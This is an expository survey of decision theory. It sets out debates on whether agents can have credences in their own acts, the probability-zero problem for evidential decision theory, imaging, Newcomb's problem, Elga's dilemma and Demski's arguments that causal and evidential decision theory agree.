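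Huw Price argued in 2007, without appealing to betting, that from her own point of view an agent has no evidence about how she will choose. He was following Frank Ramsey, who called his own present action "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". Price added in 2012 that a deliberating agent has a special authority about her own acts, which trumps any prediction of them and leaves it unjustified.

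Itzhak Gilboa defended a version of the view in "Can Free Choice Be Known?" (1994). As Hájek explains in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016), Gilboa's version, like Spohn's, is mainly a claim about models, namely that decision theorists shouldn't represent a rational agent as having credences in her options.

### What a bet on one's own act measures

Levi's first premise is the easiest to reject, because offering someone a bet can change the credence it was supposed to measure. Hájek is highly confident every night that he will fall asleep. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. In the same way, a ticket on red wine gives the diner a new reason to order red, so its price doesn't measure her credence before the offer.

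Rabinowicz also questions the step from combinations to prices. An agent may be willing to buy a ticket and perform the act, yet unwilling to buy the ticket considered by itself. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he may fail to change lanes. Levi answers that the agent controls both parts of the combination, so such doubts don't arise. If she controls only whether she accepts the ticket, she isn't deliberating about the act. This reply protects Levi's calculation, but it makes the first premise harder to believe. The price he calculates depends on which combination the agent likes best, and we still need a reason to call it her degree of belief.

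Rabinowicz describes a bet that wouldn't influence the agent's choice. She agrees to a price for a ticket without knowing whether the other party will make her buy it or sell it, and she has no opinion about which is more likely. Suppose her credence that she will order red is 0.7, and the ticket pays $1 if she does. At a price of 60 cents, she would expect to gain 10 cents by buying and lose 10 cents by selling. If she judges the agreement by the worse of these two expectations, she will accept it only at 70 cents. The price then matches her credence, and the agreement gives her no extra motive to order either wine. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this uncertain about what the other party will do, so the method has little practical use. But it shows that a credence in one's own act could be linked to betting without becoming 0 or 1.

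Hájek also objects to the rest of Levi's argument. A rational agent needn't be certain that she is rational, or that she will still be rational when she acts. Even if she is certain that she will choose the best act, she may need time to work out which act that is, and meanwhile she can have intermediate credences in all of them. And she may be able to perform an act even if she is certain that she won't. This last objection matters most to an evidentialist. If the agent can still pick up the $10 bill, it is useful for her to know the value of taking it, whether or not we call that an option.

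### Predicting and deciding at the same time

Hájek thinks that people often have opinions about what they will choose while they are still deciding. Someone deliberating about wine can judge that she is more likely to order red than to order red followed by port, and far more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. Someone torn between job offers from two universities may think she is more likely to accept one of them after that university raises the salary by $10,000, even though she is still deliberating.

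He also uses Price's argument to support the opposite conclusion. An agent knows her past choices, as an onlooker might, and can also notice which way she is leaning. Joyce had argued in 2002 that an agent's will provides further evidence, which outweighs any evidence onlookers have. If so, her special authority gives her better grounds for a credence than anyone else has. The appeal to freedom also seems to rule out credences that Price allows, namely onlookers' credences about her free choices and her own credences about the choices she will make next week.

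Hájek also objects that these credences would have to vanish and reappear. Suppose that in the afternoon the agent is 50% confident that she will order red. When she starts to deliberate at seven o'clock, she must lose this credence, and once she has decided she must acquire a new one. Neither change comes from conditionalizing on evidence. She might even read a description of someone's decision, form a credence about what that person will do, and then have to give it up on discovering that she is that person.

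Katia Vavova replies in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek never considers the most plausible version of the view, or the best argument for it. Liu and Price offer a candidate for each in *Heart of DARCness* (2019). They first argue that credence gaps of this kind are harmless. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident until lunch that the butler did it, but she has since found new evidence and is still thinking about it. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, and she doesn't yet have another. Anyone who takes time to update goes through such gaps, and Liu and Price regard deliberation as a kind of updating.

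Their main argument relies on a feature of belief that the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. If someone asks me whether I believe it will rain, I answer by thinking about the weather, not by looking for evidence about my own mind. Similarly, if the owner of a guest house asks whether I will have toast this morning, I answer by deciding. If she then asks whether I expect to order toast this morning, she seems to be asking the same question again. Whether I expect to order toast tomorrow is a different question, which I can answer by considering my habits.

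Liu and Price accept that a deliberating agent can know what she will do. They say that she knows it by deciding, and that while she is deciding she can't also treat her act as something to predict from evidence. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) uses a more extreme case to separate predicting from deciding. Neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain, and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go for a walk, though you haven't decided to.

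Liu and Price also believe that much of the dispute is about words. If we call a stored record of an earlier prediction a credence, then a deliberating agent has credences in her options. Joyce represents half-formed intentions as credences, but he agrees with Levi that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) also treats much of the dispute as verbal, and concludes that Joyce agrees in substance with the tradition he seems to reject.

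This makes the thesis more plausible but less useful for solving the probability-zero problem. A program that has read its own code may store 0 as the probability that it will take the $10. Liu and Price could say that this number isn't a credence, or that the part of the program that produced it isn't part of the deliberating agent. But if the program uses the number in the ratio formula, V($10) is still undefined. To solve the problem, the program's designer has to keep it from using the number and give it another way to calculate V($10).

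### What remains of evidential decision theory

If the strong thesis is true, P(A) has no value, and in general neither does P(S and A). The ratio formula no longer gives 0/0 because there are no numbers to divide. The agent still needs P(S given A) to evaluate A, so she has to get it in some other way.

Hájek had already drawn this conclusion in 2003, as part of his argument that conditional probability isn't defined as a ratio. An agent can have probabilities conditional on her acts without any opinion about how likely she is to perform them. Hájek quotes Dorothy Edgington, who thinks it would be absurd if an agent had to work out how likely she was to do something before judging what would follow from it. If the philosophers who reject credences in acts are right, every decision is a counterexample to the ratio formula.

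Hájek therefore had a motive to accept the strong thesis. In 2016 he acknowledged that it would give him gaps "as mundane as choosing red wine over white", but said he couldn't in good conscience use them. He still prefers to take the conditional probabilities in Jeffrey's formula as basic.

According to Rabinowicz, the agent would lack some conditional and unconditional probabilities, and she would have to be able to extend the rest to a complete set that obeys the ratio formula wherever the condition has positive probability. For the two bills, this requirement is as permissive as Popper's axioms, so she may still undervalue the $10 even though, under the thesis, she no longer believes that she will take the $5.

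Jeffrey's own theory would need bigger changes. He derives probabilities and desirabilities from an agent's preferences among all propositions, including propositions about her acts. According to his averaging rule, the desirability of "I take the $5 or the $10" depends on how probable each act is, so without those probabilities it would have no definite desirability. Levi concludes that Jeffrey's theory is unacceptable, and that acceptable theories evaluate each option using the probabilities of its consequences given that option. But he notes that these theories give acts the same expected utilities as Jeffrey's formula does, so little would change for an evidentialist who cares about which acts a theory recommends rather than how it derives probabilities and desirabilities.

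A causalist may lose more, because the gaps spread. If Hájek believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then a credence that she will worry is also a credence that he will go. Rabinowicz gives the general rule for an act A and any proposition E whose probability depends on whether the agent performs A:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not-A)] / [P(E given A) − P(E given not-A)]

In Joyce's version of the shooting case, the probability that the agent has the lesion is 30% overall, 75% given that she shoots, and 12.5% given that she refrains. Her credence that she will shoot must be (0.30 − 0.125)/(0.75 − 0.125) = 28%. If she isn't allowed a credence in shooting, she has to give up at least one of the other three figures. An evidentialist can give up the 30%, because she needs only the two conditional probabilities to value shooting at −5 and refraining at 0, but a causalist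 can't evaluate shooting without it. Hájek uses cases like this to show that CDT seems to require credences in one's options.

Newcomb's problem is easier for the causalist, since taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever her credence that the million is there. Levi nevertheless denies that it is a proper decision problem. He assumes that the story specifies the probability of each choice given each forecast. To work out the probability of each forecast given her choice, the agent also needs credences in the forecasts, and these, combined with the probabilities in the story, determine a credence in each of her acts. Jeffrey later gave a similar reason for calling such problems ill posed. Levi's argument doesn't apply if the agent knows directly how often the predictor is right about people who take one box and about people who take two.

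### Ratifiability and inclinations

Jeffrey's ratifiability test uses probabilities conditional on both a decision and an act. The strong thesis rules out only unconditional credences in an agent's options, so she can still run the test if she takes the conditional probabilities as basic. She then no longer needs a real chance of slipping (deciding on one act but performing another) for these probabilities to be defined, but she still has to judge what a slip would be evidence for.

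Eells's tickle defence also remains tenable, because it concerns conditional probabilities. The claim is that once the agent takes her inclination into account, the million is equally probable given either act. Because these probabilities are equal, the denominator in Rabinowicz's rule is zero, and the rule can't determine a credence in her act. She may therefore have a credence in the million without having one in taking one box. But she may not treat the inclination as evidence about which act she will perform.

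Theories of deliberation as a gradual process lose more, because their agents repeatedly revise how likely they are to perform each act. Skyrms's agents do this, and so does Joyce's agent in the shooting case, who revises her credences until she is 50% confident that she has the lesion. Joyce describes two ways of getting there:

| What the agent holds fixed | Final credence that she will shoot | Probability of the lesion given that she shoots |
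|---|---|---|
| How likely each act is, with and without the lesion | 40% | 87.5% |
| How likely the lesion is, given each act | 60% | 75% |

Joyce leans towards the first, on which the agent accepts that the lesion affects her choice as much as anyone's. The second suits an agent who thinks her will is free of such influences. Either way, a causalist ends up indifferent between the acts. An evidentialist would still refrain, because shooting is worth −7.5 in the first row and −5 in the second.

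Here the agent's credence in her act affects how she evaluates it, contrary to Spohn's claim that it has no role. It is evidence about what would happen if she shot, though not a reason to shoot. Joyce says that the agent's credences about her acts begin as predictions and end as measures of how strongly she is motivated towards each act. Liu and Price could accept these credences, since she arrives at them by deliberating. But once she has settled on one act, her credence in the other may be zero, which brings back the original difficulty.

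Rabinowicz suggests another use for such credences. An agent can save time by not thinking much about an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose. This is sensible at a restaurant, but the agent who expects to take the $5 would save time by ignoring the one option she ought to reconsider.

### Equal chances

Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, explores the idea that a choice is genuinely one's own only if, just before one makes it, the objective chances favour no option over any other. This would remove the zero by giving every option a substantial probability. With two options, each has a chance of one half. Hájek thinks that an agent who learns the chance of her own choice should adopt it as her credence. If she does, the ratio formula gives both bills their usual values, and she takes the $10.

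Stern aims to show how an agent could follow EDT's formula and reach the causalist's answers. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that an agent should regard her choice as an intervention, which sets her act from outside the system of causes she is considering. Causally unconnected things are normally independent, so an intervention would be no evidence about a forecast it can't affect.

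Stern points out that this is true of chances but can fail for credences. Suppose one weather forecaster puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai at 80% each, another puts both at 40%, and you trust them equally. Each forecaster treats the two events as independent. But if you see rain in New Orleans, you have reason to trust the first forecaster more, so your credence in bad air rises from 60% to about 67%.

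The same can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On one, the chance that she takes one box and the chance that the million is there are both 90%, and on the other, both are 10%. Her choice and the million are independent on each hypothesis. Given that she takes one box, the probability of the million is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and given that she takes two, it is 18%. The expected payoff is therefore $820,000 for one box and $181,000 for two.

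If the chance that she takes one box is 50% on both hypotheses, her choice is no evidence about which hypothesis is true, so the probability of the million is 50% whatever she does. One box is then worth $500,000 and two boxes are worth $501,000, so EDT agrees with CDT. Stern argues that a strong enough constraint on the chances makes the two theories agree generally.

The drawback is that people facing a reliable predictor should then doubt that they are making a genuine choice. Stern's interventionist accepts this and tells them to decide as if the choice were genuine. An evidentialist who wants to take one box has no reason to follow this advice. Stern leaves open whether the constraint is true, and acknowledges that upbringing, genes and personality seem to dispose us to choose in particular ways.

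A deterministic program is a harder case, since the chance of each of its acts is already 0 or 1. On this view it makes no genuine choices, but it still has to calculate which bill to take. Equal chances also don't help an agent who can press a button at any instant in the next minute, because if every instant must have the same real-valued chance, that chance is zero.

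## Causal supposition as an alternative to conditioning

A causalist asks what would happen if the agent performed an act, and she can often answer this without dividing by the act's probability.

### Imaging

To value an act, a causalist needs a rule that turns the agent's credences into the ones she should use when she supposes the act. One such rule is imaging, which David Lewis described in 1976. It treats the agent's credence as spread over possible worlds, each of which is a complete way things might be. Imaging on an act keeps the probability of each world where she performs the act and moves the probability of every other world to the nearest world where she does perform it, meaning the one that differs least from the original. In the more general form that *Decision and foreknowledge* uses, a world's probability may be spread over several others. Conditioning instead removes the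 worlds where she doesn't perform the act and scales up the probabilities of the rest. This is impossible if she is certain that she won't perform the act, because the remaining worlds then have a total probability of zero.

Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem is certain that she will take the $5, and 80% confident that the $10 bill is genuine rather than a worthless forgery. When she images on taking the $10, 0.8 of her credence moves to a world where she takes a genuine bill and 0.2 to a world where she takes a forgery. Taking the $10 is then worth 0.8 × 10 = $8, so she takes it. In the original problem she has no doubts about the bill, and the value is $10. In both cases, the value comes from what she already believes about the bill, which her act doesn't influence, so "always $5" is no longer a solution.

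Imaging also handles Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic ray problem, which trembles did not solve. Conditioning gave the right-hand path a value of −90 instead of 10 because the agent took it only when damaged. Under imaging, going right has a value of almost exactly 10, because no ray strikes in nearly all worlds, and in the nearest world to each of these where the agent goes right, it is undamaged.

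A causalist can conclude that the repairs to EDT are unnecessary, since her own theory doesn't use probabilities conditional on acts of probability zero. But imaging doesn't supply the conditional probabilities an evidentialist wants. If the agent in Newcomb's problem is certain that she will take one box, imaging assigns two-boxing the same value that a causalist would, because the opaque box has the same contents in the nearest world where she takes both. So imaging removes the difficulty by replacing EDT, which doesn't help someone who thinks one-boxing is right.

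Some other versions of CDT don't avoid the difficulty. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, list several accounts of causal supposition. On one of them, the probability of an outcome on the supposition of an act is the agent's best estimate of the objective chance of the outcome given the act. In a deterministic world, any act the agent doesn't perform has a chance of zero, so these conditional chances are undefined too. Williamson and Sandgren suggest using Popper functions for them, which evidentialists also use.

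### Bets on the past and the laws

A world is deterministic if its laws, together with its state at any one time, entail everything that happens in it. Suppose our world is deterministic and you didn't blink a moment ago. The distant past and the laws then entail that you didn't blink, so if you had blinked, either the distant past would have been different or the laws would not all have been true. But as Dorr (2016) points out in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, we are inclined to say that the distant past would have been the same and the laws would still have been true.

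On Lewis's account, the nearest world where you blink matches ours until just before the blink, when a small "miracle" breaks our laws. Dorr instead takes the nearest world to be one that obeys our laws but whose past differs slightly from ours all the way back. The choice between these accounts makes no difference to most decisions, but Arif Ahmed devised bets where it does.

Kment presents one of them in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. An agent who is certain of determinism must either raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws, makes it inevitable that she keeps her arm down.

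| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keeps it down | $1 | −$10 |

She knows that P is true if she keeps her arm down and false if she raises it. So she can only lose a dollar by raising it and can only win a dollar by keeping it down. But P is about yesterday, and on Lewis's account yesterday would have been the same whatever she did. If p is her credence in P, the causal values are

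C(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

C(keep down) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Under imaging, raising her arm is worth $9 more than keeping it down for every value of p. If she is certain that she will keep it down, p is 1, and imaging values raising it at $10, even though she is certain she can't win that prize. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed uses a bet of this kind to argue for the claim in his title.

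If an evidentialist gives both acts positive probability, she values raising her arm at −$1 and keeping it down at $1. If she is certain that she will keep it down, the value of raising it is undefined, and she has to supply one. In this case she can justify choosing −$1. Since she is certain of determinism, she can raise her arm only if P is false, so an infinitesimal probability of raising it would go entirely to that case.

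Ahmed's other bet concerns the laws themselves. Suppose a scientist is 90% confident of a deterministic theory L. She must affirm it or deny it, and she values saying something true at 1 and saying something false at 0. If L is true and she affirms it, then on Lewis's account the nearest world where she denies it contains a miracle that violates L, so her denial would be true. If L is true and she denies it, the nearest world where she affirms it also violates L, so her affirmation would be false. Let a be her credence that she will affirm L, and assume that this is independent of whether L is true. If we also assume that a false L would still be false whatever she said, then

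C(affirm) = 0.9a

C(deny) = 0.9a + 0.1

She should therefore deny a theory that she is 90% sure of. If she is certain she will affirm it, her denial has probability zero, and imaging gives the denial the highest possible value, 1.

Dorr's account keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary, so it gives the right answer to both bets. But Williamson and Sandgren reply with the case of a scientist who is certain of determinism and nearly certain that the universe was once in a particular state. If the past varies with what she says, CDT permits her to deny that the universe was ever in that state, for the same reason as before. Someone can offer a bet on the laws or on the past, whichever a causalist allows to vary.

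### Elga's dilemma

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga proves that no way of supposing acts allows both of the verdicts a causalist would like to reach. The first is that if you care only about speaking the truth and are confident of a deterministic theory, you must say yes when asked whether it is true. The second is that you must take two boxes in a problem like Newcomb's.

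Fusco sets out the proof in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* using two problems. In both, an agent who is confident of a deterministic theory D can raise her hand or keep it down. In the first problem, raising it wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. For the second problem, let H be the proposition that the past was in a state that, according to D, leads to her raising her hand. She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, and an extra $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. Keeping it down corresponds to taking two boxes.

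Elga assumes that supposing an act never gives any probability to a combination that D rules out. So if we suppose that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true, and H is at least as probable as D. If we suppose that she keeps it down, H can be true only if D is false, and H is at most as probable as not-D.

Now suppose that raising her hand is right in the first problem. Then D must be more probable on the supposition that she raises it than not-D is on the supposition that she doesn't. Putting these together,

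P(H, supposing she raises it) ≥ P(D, supposing she raises it) > P(not-D, supposing she keeps it down) ≥ P(H, supposing she keeps it down)

So H is more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand. If the difference is even 1%, raising it adds $10,000 to her expected winnings in the second problem and costs only $1,000, so she should in effect take one box. If the difference is smaller, a large enough prize leads to the same conclusion.

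### Replies that bring conditioning back

Williamson and Sandgren use impossible worlds to keep both the past and the laws fixed. Suppose L is true and the scientist affirms it. In the nearest world where she denies it, L is still true and the past is the same, although L and that past together entail that she affirms L. Her denial would be false, so affirming L is worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1. Their approach also rejects Elga's assumption, since it gives probability to combinations that the laws rule out.

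It doesn't help with the bet on the past, where the mistake was to take such combinations seriously. For that bet, *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) adds a rule that an agent should give no weight to an outcome she knows would violate the laws. In the paper's example, Simone can bet on a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99% likely to be true. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if it is true, the laws determine that she won't bet. In ordinary CDT, the bet is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90. Under the new rule, she ignores the car and conditions on the proposition's being false, so the bet is worth −$10 and she refuses it.

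If Simone becomes certain of the proposition, the condition "the proposition is false" has probability zero, and the ratio formula no longer gives the bet a value. Betting then also has probability zero, since she knows the laws prevent it. The rule therefore brings back the evidentialist's problem. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon also doubts that the amended theory can always recommend two boxes in Newcomb's problem.

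Kment's rule for both of Ahmed's bets is that the agent should evaluate an act on the assumption that it is compatible with everything her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. In the bet on the past, raising her arm is compatible with the past and the laws only if P is false, so it is worth −$1 and she keeps her arm down. If she is certain of determinism, an act is compatible with the past and the laws only if she performs it, so assuming that it is compatible amounts to conditioning on the act, and Kment's theory agrees with EDT. If she is certain that the past and the laws are compatible with both acts, Kment's theory agrees with CDT.

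Consider Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor and an agent who is 50% confident that the million is there:

| What the agent is certain of | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The past and the laws determine her choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| They leave both choices open | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The second row applies even if she thinks the past and the laws make one of the choices 99.99% likely. Some will find it odd that the last hundredth of a percent makes so much difference. Kment answers that the probability of the million, conditional on an act's being possible, changes just as abruptly, so we should expect the values to change with it. His theory also faces the probability-zero problem, because an agent who is certain that determinism is true and that she won't perform an act gives probability zero to the act's being possible. She can't condition on that possibility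 without one of the repairs that evidentialists use.

Fusco keeps ordinary CDT and rejects a different step in Elga's argument. The proof assumes that the agent evaluates her acts with the same credences in both problems. But an agent's credences about what she will do can change once she learns what the prizes are, and Fusco thinks they should.

She illustrates this with an agent in Hoboken who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. An accurate predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted the agent would go. If the agent is 75% confident that the prediction was Hoboken, staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. On Skyrms's theory of deliberation, the agent becomes surer that she will stay, and then stays. In a second problem, the predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if the prediction was Hoboken, and has left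 $5 in Secaucus whatever the prediction was. Going is now better by $5 whatever the agent believes, so she becomes surer that she will go. She starts both problems with the same credences, but they differ by the time she acts. Elga's agent could likewise raise her hand in one problem and keep it down in the other.

If the agent faces both of Elga's problems at once, her total payoff is the sum of her payoffs in each. If the prize for betting correctly on D is $2,000, keeping her hand down no longer guarantees her more than raising it would, so a causalist can raise her hand without giving up two-boxing.

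Fusco's agent changes her credences by Jeffrey conditionalization, which requires the probability of each state given each act. She can't use this rule to raise an act's probability from zero, since the probabilities conditional on that act are undefined. Imaging would still give her a value for the act, but she couldn't begin the deliberation that Fusco uses to answer Elga.

### Demski's argument that the theories agree

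For a couple of years, Demski argued that CDT and EDT give the same advice if we describe a decision problem to both in the same way. His description is a Bayes net, a diagram with an arrow from each factor to the things that depend directly on it. He made four assumptions:

1. The diagram represents both the causes and the probabilities correctly. CDT interprets the arrows as causes, while EDT uses only the probabilities.
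2. Every act has at least some minimum probability.
3. The agent knows its mixed strategy, meaning the probability with which it will perform each act.
4. Nothing influences the act directly except that strategy.

The fourth assumption ensures that, once the agent knows its strategy, the act provides no further evidence about anything that came before it. The act can then be evidence only about its own effects, so conditioning on it gives the same probabilities as causally supposing it. The second assumption ensures that these conditional probabilities exist.

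Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts only the agent's strategy, and the agent knows that it will take one box with probability 60%. The agent's act then reveals nothing more about the opaque box, so both theories recommend taking two boxes. If the predictor can foresee the act itself, the act and the forecast are correlated even given the strategy. Demski would then draw the forecast as an effect of the act, so both theories would recommend taking one box.

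Most causalists would reject that diagram because the forecast came first. Demski uses "CDT" to mean a version that counts logical dependence as a kind of causation. He considers the fourth assumption the most doubtful. One reader objected that if two distant copies of a deterministic agent receive the same information, their acts are perfectly correlated but can't cause each other.

Demski later used infinitesimals to relax the second assumption. If the minimum probability is infinitesimal, or conditional probabilities are limits like Taylor's, the same reasoning covers acts with probability zero. Taylor's existence proof also made it more plausible that an agent could know its own strategy. But the argument shows only that the theories agree if both take their values from the same diagram and the same limit. A causalist who values the act by the nearest world has no reason to do that.

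Demski gave up the general view because of the transparent Newcomb problem. An agent who sees a full box should expect that if it took both boxes, it would never have faced this choice outside the simulation. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he explains that neither evidential conditioning nor learning from exploration gives the agent this expectation.

### Betting against the causalist

Demski also tried to show that a causalist whose expectations differ from the conditional ones can be made to lose money. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, which he later replaced with a revised version, he uses the Death in Damascus problem. An agent can stay in Damascus or flee, but Death has already predicted where she will be and is waiting there. A causalist who is equally likely to do either thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, whichever she does. But conditional on either action, she is almost certain to die.

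A bookmaker offers her a bet to make along with her choice. It costs 1 and pays 3 if she survives. Its causal expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she accepts. After she acts, but before she learns anything else, he offers her 0.5 in return for a promise to pay him 3 if she survives. She now knows what she has done and sees no chance of surviving, so she accepts again.

| | She dies | She survives |
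|---|---|---|
| First bet | −1 | +2 |
| Second bet | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

She makes the first bet even if she foresees the second, because the bookmaker will offer the second in any case. An evidentialist would refuse the first bet, since she sees no chance of surviving given either act.

A reader objected that the argument may not work for the cosmic ray case. Suppose going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and being hit by a ray that sends the agent right lowers the value by another 1,000. The causal value of going right is about −10 and the evidential value is −1,010. To exploit the difference, a bookmaker has to get the agent to go right. If he charges 1 for a bet that pays 12 when the agent goes right without being hit, going right with the bet is worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, and a healthy agent chooses it. But then going right is no longer a sign of damage, and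 the difference disappears. Demski suggested making the bets too small to change which act is best, though he admitted that this might not always be enough.

He was also unsure how much a guaranteed loss should count against a theory. Both CDT and EDT can lead an agent to make plans she later abandons, and he came to wonder why this kind of inconsistency should matter more than the others. He thought the guaranteed loss might be a better argument for choosing policies in advance than for making CDT match EDT.

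Even if the argument succeeds, it has less force against improbable acts. If a set of bets costs the agent $100 when she performs a certain act and nothing otherwise, her expected loss is $1 if the act has a probability of 1%, a hundredth of a cent if the probability is one in a million, and zero if the probability is zero.

A causalist who is certain that she will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can therefore value taking only one box at $10,000, whereas an evidentialist would value it at $990,000. The causalist's valuation gives her no reason to take only one box, so the bookmaker never collects on a bet that depends on her doing so.
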